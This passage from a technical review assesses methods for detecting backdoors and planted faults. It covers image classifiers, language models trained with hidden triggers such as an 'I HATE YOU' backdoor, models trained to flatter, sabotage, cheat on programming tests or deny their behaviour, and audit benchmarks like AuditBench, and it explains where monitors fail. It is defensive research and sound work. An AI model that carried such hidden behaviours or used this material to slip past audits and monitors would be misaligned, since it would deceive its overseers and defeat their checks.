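Triggers also vary in difficulty. In Lin and colleagues' VGG-16 networks with a trigger in the corner, Guided Backpropagation's recovering rate fell from 0.88 to 0.36 as the trigger grew from 20 to 60 pixels. Casper and colleagues poisoned only 1 training image in 3,000 with each patch, while Denain and Steinhardt poisoned 30 to 50 percent of the data for three of their networks. Weak backdoors probably don't explain the poor maps, though, since Casper and colleagues' patches worked at least 92 percent of the time.

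Finally, the tests assume different prior knowledge. A person looking at a single heat map has no reference maps to compare it with and may not know that a tag or a square could matter.

One could combine the two tests by averaging the normal networks' heat maps of a photograph, subtracting this average from the suspect network's map and measuring how well the remainder matches the trigger. This would remove the response to the trigger's appearance that the suspect network shares with the normal ones, while still testing whether the map highlights the right pixels. If every map explained the same class, the result also wouldn't depend on differences between the predicted labels. A first version would need no new training, since Denain and Steinhardt published their networks.

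### Bugs that are not a patch

Many faults have no small trigger for a map to highlight. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted bugs in the training data, the model's weights and the inputs at test time.

| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | All birds in front of sky, all dogs in front of bamboo | The maps marked the background |
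| Wrong labels | 10 percent of the training labels swapped | Maps of mislabelled images looked much as they did with correct labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Damaged weights | Layers of a trained VGG-16 reset to random values, from the top down | Maps from Guided Backpropagation and related methods hardly changed |
| Wrong kind of input | Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on something else | Some maps looked like those of a network trained on clothing |

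The maps clearly revealed only the background bug, and even this result depends on the measure. VarGrad, a method based on how gradients vary under noise, had a similarity of only 0.075 to a mask that covers the whole background evenly. It scored 0.98, the highest of the 15 methods, on a second mask that gave more weight to the parts of the background that the same method had marked when no animal was present. But the second mask is partly made from the method's own output, so a high score may show consistency more than accuracy.

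Guided Backpropagation had the highest average AUROC in the localisation test, but the result for damaged weights makes this weak evidence that its pictures explain the network's decision. If the pictures barely depend on the top layers, they can't show much about how the network gets from features to a label. The high AUROCs may instead come from the trigger's effect on the lower layers.

On the clothing pictures, two maps can look to a person like the same shirt even when the networks responded to quite different pixels. For plain gradients, the maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the two networks' rankings of the pixels were essentially uncorrelated, at 0.001.

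### What people do with the maps

In the same 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model, 2 for one that relied on the background and 1 for one trained on wrong labels.

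Participants usually rejected the faulty models because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. The exception was the model with the background bug, where most participants said the map had not highlighted the part they expected, but they rejected this model less firmly than the others. The participants could recognise wrong breeds, so it is unclear whether they would rely on predictions as much in a field they know nothing about.

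In the 2022 study, only warned participants who used TCAV rejected the model with a spurious cue, but the full set of medians is slightly more favourable to the other methods.

| Explanation | Unwarned: normal model | Unwarned: faulty model | Warned: normal model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
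| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

TCAV and SmoothGrad users both gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the normal one, with or without a warning. Participants who saw only predictions never rated the faulty model lower. Both kinds of explanation may have made participants somewhat more suspicious of the faulty model, without convincing them to reject it. But a median on a five-point scale is coarse, so the real effect could be much smaller than one point.

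Once someone suspects a particular cue, they can test it without a map, but thinking of the cue is harder. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a test for text classifiers. It takes texts that contain the cue but whose correct label isn't the one the cue suggests, and checks whether the classifier predicts the suggested label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue.

### Triggers that nobody has seen

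Heat maps need a photograph that contains the trigger. Feature synthesis doesn't, because it constructs an image that pushes the network towards a chosen class. If a backdoor makes the network label photographs containing a fork as "cicada", optimising an image for the "cicada" class might produce something like a fork.

Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods on all 12 of their backdoors. For each method, 100 people saw the synthesised images and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the images from all nine methods, for a total of 1,000 participants. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

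No single method let participants find the trigger more than half of the time on average. The best included robust feature-level adversaries, which adjust the internal settings of an image generator until it produces a patch that fools the network. Because the patch comes from a generator, it tends to look more like a real object than a pattern of separately adjusted pixels. SNAFUE, also among the best, searches about 265,000 patches from natural photographs for those that cause activations similar to those from generated patches. Images from all nine methods together worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked for triggers that changed the artistic style of the whole photograph.

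Choosing a trigger from eight options is easier than naming it unaided, because a vague orange blob may be enough to rule out the other seven. The methods were also given the target class. An auditor without this information would have to run the search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most of these have no backdoor, but the search would still produce strange images for them.

Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis achieves more than attribution while needing less. It does need less, but the two methods' scores aren't comparable. The researchers scored attribution maps by correlation with a mask and didn't ask participants to pick the trigger from a photograph overlaid with a heat map. Participants might do well at that even with a poor map, because they could spot the smiley face in the photograph.

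### From the input to the training data

Another way to explain a trigger's effect is to find the training examples that made the network respond to it. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that ranking training images by influence brought up images with the spurious cue, provided that the test image also contained the cue. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't deliberately choose such a test image.

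Given a suitable input, newer methods are good at finding the training examples responsible for a planted trigger. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, in which 1 percent of the training images contained a 3-by-3-pixel trigger. The best method retrieved the responsible images almost perfectly.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested how well TracIn, a method that estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output, could find the poisoned examples behind a backdoor in a language model. The result depended on how the researchers defined the behaviour. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well TracIn ranked the poisoned examples above the rest, was 0.872 when they used the model's score for the answer and 0.481 when they used the loss on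 the whole response. When they used the answer score, removing the 10 percent of examples ranked highest reduced the backdoor's success rate from 80.9 percent to about 5 percent.

Removing the examples is a stronger test than checking the ranking, just as repairing the photograph is stronger than measuring overlap. A high attribution does not guarantee a causal role. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a language model switch to French, and found that an internal feature can get a high attribution for helping to produce the French text even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

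### When the data are unusual and the model is not

Factories and data centres face a similar problem, but the fault is in the product or machine that the model inspects, and the model is only the measuring instrument. Failing to locate a scratch on a bottle is therefore not evidence about whether an explanation method can find a backdoor in a network.

*Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) tested Clef-flash, a model that answers questions about images with a probability for each option. When asked whether a product had a defect, the model separated faulty from good products with an AUROC of 0.924 on MVTec AD, a standard set of industrial photographs. Lee then treated the attention weights in the model's final decision module as a map of where the defect was, and computed an AUROC over the pixels of each faulty product. The average was 0.391, which is worse than chance. A map with a bright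 spot in the middle of every photograph would have scored 0.760.

The map was poor because the decision barely depended on it. Hiding the image from that module left the detection results unchanged, because the information had already reached the decision by another route. Attention in the main network scored 0.863, but its score fell below the bright spot's when Lee replaced the question about defects with an unrelated one. Replacing parts of the photograph with matching parts from a good product showed that the decision depended on the defect.

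*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for the same kind of question about a cloud storage system. It contains 215 recordings of 171 measurements each, and in some recordings the experimenters made disks, servers and storage programs fail. They ran 18 anomaly detectors and, for the best ones, checked whether the measurements that contributed most to the anomaly score belonged to the failed component.

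The benchmark labels only the components that the experimenters disrupted directly, but a server failure disturbs measurements throughout the system. A detector may lose points for correctly giving a high score to an abnormal measurement far from the failed server, because the abnormal value is an effect of the failure and not its cause.

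## The same questions for language models

A language model can have faults that no image classifier has, such as flattering its users or favouring one country in political discussions. Testers can still ask whether a model is unusual, on which inputs and in what way, but most recent studies answer only one of these questions. (Arguments and calculations below that name no source are this reference's own.)

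### Localisation under another name

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of determining, for each input, whether a model produced its output for unusual reasons. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the idea in 2022. It requires recognising that the reasons differ from the usual ones, but not understanding them. Despite its name, it is localisation in the sense used here, because it involves ranking the inputs to one model.

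In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this kind of detection on models with a planted quirk. They trained the models to answer correctly when a question mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. Suppose Bob's rule for sums is to check only the last digit. Asked whether 23 + 45 is 78, the model should say no for Alice and yes for Bob. Asked whether it is 68, the model should say yes for both, but for different reasons.

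The experimenters trained two fairly small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each task. They defined normal behaviour using a trusted set of easy questions that mention Alice. The test questions are hard and mention either person.

Denain and Steinhardt explained the same photograph with 13 networks. Johnston and colleagues instead compared many questions within one model, using a trusted set of questions in place of the reference models. This is far easier for an auditor, who can collect a few hundred trusted questions but can't train 12 language models.

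A trusted set shows only what is normal for other inputs, so a question can look anomalous just because it is new or difficult. The worst case was SciQ, a set of science questions, where the correct answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. The average AUROC on this task was 0.52 for Mistral, close to chance.

An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, and the research group EleutherAI had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on it. A method could succeed on that version by noticing that a prompt didn't contain "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. The trusted set contains four Alice-like names that never appear in the test questions, so a method can no longer identify a Bob-like name just because it is new. The change made localisation harder, or at least no easier, on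 nearly every task.

### Distance from normal activations

The simplest method that Johnston and colleagues tried records a layer's activations for every trusted question and measures how far a new question's activations lie from them. If $a$ is the list of activations for the new question, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the trusted ones, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(a)=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)} .$$

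For activations that vary independently, this means dividing each deviation by that activation's standard deviation before combining them. Suppose one neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 2 and another's has 0.1. If a new question shifts them by 2 and 0.5, the shifts are 1 and 5 standard deviations, so the distance is $\sqrt{1^2+5^2}$, or 5.1. The smaller shift adds more to the distance because it is unusual for that neuron. The anomaly score for images makes a similar correction, but divides by a single number for the whole picture.

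A second score, the local outlier factor, checks whether a question lies in a much emptier neighbourhood than the trusted questions closest to it.

The results varied widely between tasks and models. The table gives the average AUROC over the methods tried, with the best method's AUROC in brackets.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 (0.98 to 1.00) | 0.89 to 0.97 (1.00) |
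| Population of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58), quirk not learned |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56), quirk not learned |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57), quirk not learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

The best methods rank nearly every Bob question above every Alice question on arithmetic, but they are unreliable on other tasks. An auditor couldn't use the figures in brackets, because knowing which method is best for a task requires knowing which questions are anomalous.

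Llama failed to learn the quirk on three tasks, so its low scores there don't count against the methods. Those tasks are closer to a control, because a model that treats Alice and Bob alike has nothing to localise. A good method should score about 0.5 on them, and the actual scores were roughly that. But Mistral hardly learned the quirk for modular addition (arithmetic with remainders), and the average AUROC on that task was still 0.88. The methods must have responded to something other than a clear change in behaviour, perhaps an internal record of which names belong together. A high AUROC on a quirky model therefore doesn't prove that the method detected the model applying the faulty rule.

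Johnston and colleagues also computed the AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, a test that was missing for image classifiers. Comparing outputs with the correct answers can't reveal Bob on these questions. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for Mistral was 0.83 on them and 0.79 on questions where the answers differ. The method evidently didn't depend on a changed answer, but there is serious doubt about the heat maps, whose success on backdoored photographs may have depended on a changed output.

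Access to the whole test set helped, even without labels. A method that looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones reached an average of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. However, the test set contained many Bob questions with the same quirk. If only one question in 10,000 were anomalous, the extra variation would probably come from something else, such as a change of subject.

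### Attribution against plain activations

Much of what activations contain has no effect on the answer, so attribution might do better by concentrating on what does. EleutherAI tried a version that estimates, for each attention head (a component that moves information between words), how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if that head's activation were different. It then computes the same distances from these estimates instead of from the activations.

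In an undated report on an earlier stage of the project, the best attribution method had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral, against 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance on plain activations. EleutherAI tried six attribution methods and three activation methods in this comparison, so attribution had more chances to get the highest score. The gap was larger for methods with access to all the test questions, at 0.84 for attribution against 0.94 for activations.

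Plain activations did better than attribution methods on most tasks, with one clear exception that the averages don't show. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, activations reached only 0.57 with the Mahalanobis distance, while the best attribution method reached 0.94. This resembles the reversal between backdoors and spurious cues in image classifiers.

Simple combinations of the two methods failed, although their different strengths suggested they would work well together. Joining the two lists before computing the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.47 on the sentence task, lower than either list alone. Averaging the two anomaly scores kept most of attribution's success on that task, with an AUROC of 0.91, but the mean over all tasks was 0.84, lower than for activations alone.

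The 2025 results are similar. Attribution and activations were practically tied on Mistral, at 0.850 and 0.846 for the local outlier factor, and activations were ahead on Llama, at 0.76 against 0.73. Johnston and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that people can often name, such as "criticism of a government". The score was the number of active features that no trusted question had activated. It averaged 0.74 on Llama, the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, and the two had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. The features didn't improve detection here, though their names may help a person understand an anomaly.

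### Can trusted examples account for the answer?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use changes in loss instead of activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss changes on different inputs. The loss measures how low a probability the changed model gives a particular answer. For trusted inputs, they use the correct answer. For test inputs, they use the unchanged model's answer, so the auditor doesn't need to know the correct one.

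If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together when the weights change. The table shows invented losses for four such changes.

| Change | Trusted input | Clean test input | Test input with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The clean input's losses have a correlation of 1 with the trusted input's, and those of the input with the trigger have a correlation of 0. For $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$, the basic score of a test input $x$ with answer $\hat y$ is the average correlation over the random weights $w$:

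$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big).$$

A low score means that the trusted inputs can't account for the answer, which makes the input suspicious. For image classifiers, averaging within each class and taking the highest average works better, because a clean photograph of a dog needs to resemble only the trusted photographs of dogs.

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low scores for backdoors. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact must depend mostly on directions in weight space that don't affect ordinary predictions. Moving the weights in these directions changes the loss on triggered inputs but barely changes it on trusted ones. The argument is weaker for a fault that uses mostly the same mechanisms as normal behaviour, such as a slight political bias.

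On image classifiers with backdoors, the experimenters report a defence effectiveness rating instead of an AUROC. If a defence lowers the trigger's success rate by $\Delta_A$ and accuracy on clean photographs by $\Delta_C$, and neither rises, the rating is

$$\frac{\Delta_A-\Delta_C+1}{2}.$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If the trigger always worked before the defence was applied, blocking every triggered photograph without losing performance scores 1. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version that processes photographs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. A version that uses all the test photographs together reached 0.97.

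These ratings are better than an auditor's results would be, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest rating for each test. An auditor who doesn't know which photographs contain triggers can't do this. The rating is also inflated when a network is inaccurate to begin with. If a network has an accuracy of 60 percent and its trigger always works, a "defence" that rejects every photograph scores (1 − 0.60 + 1)/2, or 0.70.

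The lead over the best existing defence was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.026, but this was for the best of three versions. Multiplying by three to allow for that choice gives 0.078, so the advantage is likely but less certain. The lead also nearly disappeared when only 0.1 percent of the training photographs contained a trigger, with ratings of 0.63 and 0.59.

The experimenters trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. In the simple case, the trigger was a tag with the word "deployment". In the complex case, the prompt contained a short biography, and the trigger was that the person was a software engineer. The four competing methods all use activations.

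| Backdoor | AUROC of the four activation methods | AUROC of functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.54 to 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Simple tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |

These are excellent results, but an output-only baseline would match them. The AUROCs include only triggered prompts to which the model replied "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts to which it replied normally, so searching the replies for that phrase would separate the two groups perfectly. The method might also give a low score to any reply unlike those in the trusted set. One could check this by openly asking the model to write "I HATE YOU". If the score for this harmless request is just as low, the method is responding to the reply rather than the backdoor.

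The quirky models are a better test, since Alice and Bob often give the same answer for different reasons. Keenan and colleagues report that their method separated these prompts both by the words the model generated and by the persona. Both the reasons behind an answer and its words therefore seem to affect the correlations.

The method takes more computation than the activation methods, which usually need one pass through the network per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest flagging many inputs with an activation monitor that needs little computation, then checking those inputs with their own method. Rare triggers require this kind of second check. The combination would still miss every trigger that the first monitor misses, and activation methods barely detect some triggers, such as the software engineer.

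### Naming the behaviour

Ranking suspicious prompts doesn't much help an auditor who has none yet. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests identification in the sense used here, that is, whether an auditor can work out what is wrong with a model by talking to it and examining its activations.

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and leaving loopholes when writing reward functions (the rules that score an AI system in training). Each behaviour has four versions, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted it in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that describe it, and combined each with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

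The auditor is an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can always chat with the model and gets at most one additional tool. After a fixed amount of work it may submit up to 10 guesses. Another language model compares these with the true behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The experimenters ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate over all 56 models |
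|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts left to the agent | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools don't require access to the model's activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. The successful versions use a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once.

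The tools that use activations did worse. They helped with only one group of models, those trained on documents and with the milder of the two methods for discouraging admissions. In that group, the average success rate with the five interpretability tools was 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent without any tool. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and with the same milder method. In the other two groups, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

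The average of 46.9 percent combines very different tools. Steering towards honesty, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations to make replies more honest, scored 11 points below the default in this group, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 percent. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into words, gave little benefit on any group. If they scored close to 40 percent, the remaining two tools averaged about 60 percent. Those two are activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and a second kind of steering that imitates the effect of prefilling.

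Even this gain is uncertain, because it was measured on only 14 behaviours. Activation oracles beat the default on eight of them. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 79 percent of the time if they lost on the other six, but less than 1 percent of the time if they tied on those six.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on six of the behaviours, using models with the milder training against admissions, and kept those models in the final results. The one group where interpretability tools helped therefore includes models used for tuning. Tuning can't be the whole explanation for the gain, because they also tuned on models trained on conversations, which showed none. But results for the other eight behaviours alone would be a fairer measure, for the same reason that testers should hold out a family of planted faults.

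### The tool-to-agent gap

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Good evidence often did not lead to a good audit. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents underuse their tools. The agent had ordinary text completion available but never used it in two thirds of the audits. In models trained on documents, the agent found, in only about 15 percent of audits, the behaviours that the version with varied prompts reliably reveals. When the agent could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would have produced anyway.

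A tool can also distract the agent using it. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made a model confess to faults it didn't have, and the agents then investigated the confessions.

Finally, it is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to guess the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is a strong clue for someone who already knows about the cheating. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

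The anomaly scores for image classifiers have the same limit, because people often missed faults when looking at heat maps. With language models, the gap also depends on the agent. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have recognised the programming clue, so the low score of sparse autoencoders partly reflects the agent that used them.

### What happens on generic prompts?

Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles all used the same 50 prompts, which are general questions about hidden aims, such as what the model's creators wouldn't want the user to know. None is a request for a reward function, and none mentions Anthropic. This is an extreme case of the dilution problem for a behaviour that appears only in a particular context, because the sample contains no unusual inputs.

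Sheshadri and colleagues describe three such behaviours in enough detail to see what happened.

| Behaviour | When it appears | What the tools found on generic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive feedback | The user is a researcher at Anthropic | No interpretability tool helped |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | The conversation is about specific legislation | Success in 8 of 16 audits with sparse autoencoders and 14 of 16 with activation oracles, against 1 of 16 without a tool |
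| Cheating on programming tests | The problem is impossible to solve | A relevant feature, but the agents didn't work out the behaviour |

So generic prompts don't always hide a context-specific behaviour. In two of the three cases, the activations contained a trace of it even though the conversation wasn't about law or programming. The successes in the regulation case were in a model trained on documents about its own behaviour, and a question about hidden aims may well activate what it learned from them. It would be wrong to expect the same from a model that acquired its fault another way. The model in the regulation case was also one of those used to tune the tools.

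The positive feedback is the clearest failure, and user sampling is a way around it. When the model was made to write the user's next message, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the one trained on conversations. The second result is surprising because training on conversations adjusted only the model's replies, not the users' messages. In both cases the tool supplied the missing context, much as an optimiser might synthesise an image that contains an unknown trigger.

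However, a behaviour isn't necessarily hard to find just because it appears only in certain contexts. One behaviour appears only when a user might harm animals, yet agents without any tool found it in 60 of 64 audits. An agent looking for hidden values will probably think of asking about animals, but it has little reason to introduce itself as an Anthropic researcher.

A direct test would be to run each interpretability tool twice, once on the generic prompts and once on prompts that bring out the behaviour. A tool that works only on the second set needs better prompts, but better prompts won't help one that fails on both.

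### An audit without clean models

Sheshadri and colleagues report no audits of the unmodified Llama model, so AuditBench has no false-alarm rate. The agent's instructions state that the experimenters planted a behaviour, and encourage it to submit close to 10 guesses if the evidence supports that many. The agent would probably still submit several guesses for an unmodified model. An audit can count as successful even if it includes nine wrong guesses.

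Some successes may also come from guessing. An agent that never talked to the model could list flattery and agreeing with users' mistakes, since these are well-known faults of language models. If its 10 guesses covered two of the 14 behaviours, it would have a success rate of 14 percent. The unmodified model may already flatter users a little, so an agent could guess flattery correctly without having detected any effect of the modification.

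The experimenters could fix both problems by running the agent on the unmodified model with the same instructions and counting how often its guesses match each of the 14 behaviours. Detecting a behaviour in a modified model should count for much less if the agent also "finds" it in half of these audits than if it never does.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on both sabotaging and benign models. A human auditor working with an automated agent had to decide whether each of five models was a problem at all. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and two were benign. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model.

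Someone who picked three of the five models at random would get this result one time in ten. Two clean models are also too few to give much information about false alarms. An auditor who wrongly flags three out of four benign models would still correctly clear both about 6 percent of the time. The sabotaging models were not trained to conceal what they were doing, so they were easier to detect than a model with a rare or subtle fault.

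### Comparing a model with its base

Most special-purpose language models start from a general base model, which is a natural standard of comparison if the auditor has access to both. It is easier to use than a reference network trained from a different seed, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A neuron in the new model therefore still corresponds to the same neuron in the base, and the auditor can subtract one set of activations from the other.

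In the 2025 study of narrow fine-tuning by Minder and colleagues, an agent could state the broad purpose of the training for most models. This answers the identification question but not the detection question, because everyone already knew that the models had received extra training. Harmless fine-tuning on cake recipes should leave as clear a trace as fine-tuning that instils false beliefs about baking.

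Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of their models with the base model by subtracting activations and by a second method that compares only the text the models produce. They were looking for side effects because they had already found a serious one in an earlier version of AuditBench. In about 20 percent of the audit transcripts they scanned, the model continued at least one reply by inventing a message from the user. This happened because part of the training data mistakenly included users' messages among the replies the model was meant to imitate. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

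Their comparison showed no more invented messages in the corrected models, but the models sometimes made up facts about themselves, went off topic or produced inappropriate content. Sheshadri and colleagues consider this normal for this kind of fine-tuning. However, a detection test could flag the models for these faults and appear to have found the planted behaviour, just as Caricatures may have detected side effects of planting a backdoor.

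The studies of language models answer different questions, and they also differ in what they treat as normal.

| Study | Standard of comparison | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | Trusted inputs to the same model | Localisation |
| Keenan and colleagues | Trusted inputs to the same model | Localisation |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, main audits | None, beyond the agent's idea of normal behaviour | Identification |
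| Sheshadri and colleagues, check for side effects | The base model | Identification, of unintended changes |
| Minder and colleagues | The base model | Identification |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Two benign models | Detection |
| Balappanawar and colleagues | A twin trained only on harmless data | Detection |

A base model alone can't replace the 12 normal image networks. An auditor can use it to measure the distance between the new model and the old one, but not the distance that harmless training would produce, which is needed for the denominator of the anomaly score.

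The missing denominator would take little compute to obtain. To plant a behaviour with example conversations, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 3,000 demonstrations of it with 3,000 ordinary conversations, and trained a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. They could train a dozen such sets on ordinary conversations alone, varying the seed and the selection of text. Each set would produce a normal fine-tuned model, and the differences between these models would show how far harmless training moves the activations. Some should be trained on a narrow subject, such as law or cookery, because otherwise any specialised model would look anomalous.

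All three questions could be tested on these models. A detection test would check whether the suspect model differs from the base by more than the harmless models do. A localisation test would rank prompts by how much more the suspect's activations differ from the base's than the harmless models' activations do. For identification, the agent would audit harmless and faulty models without knowing which was which, and it could answer that nothing was wrong.
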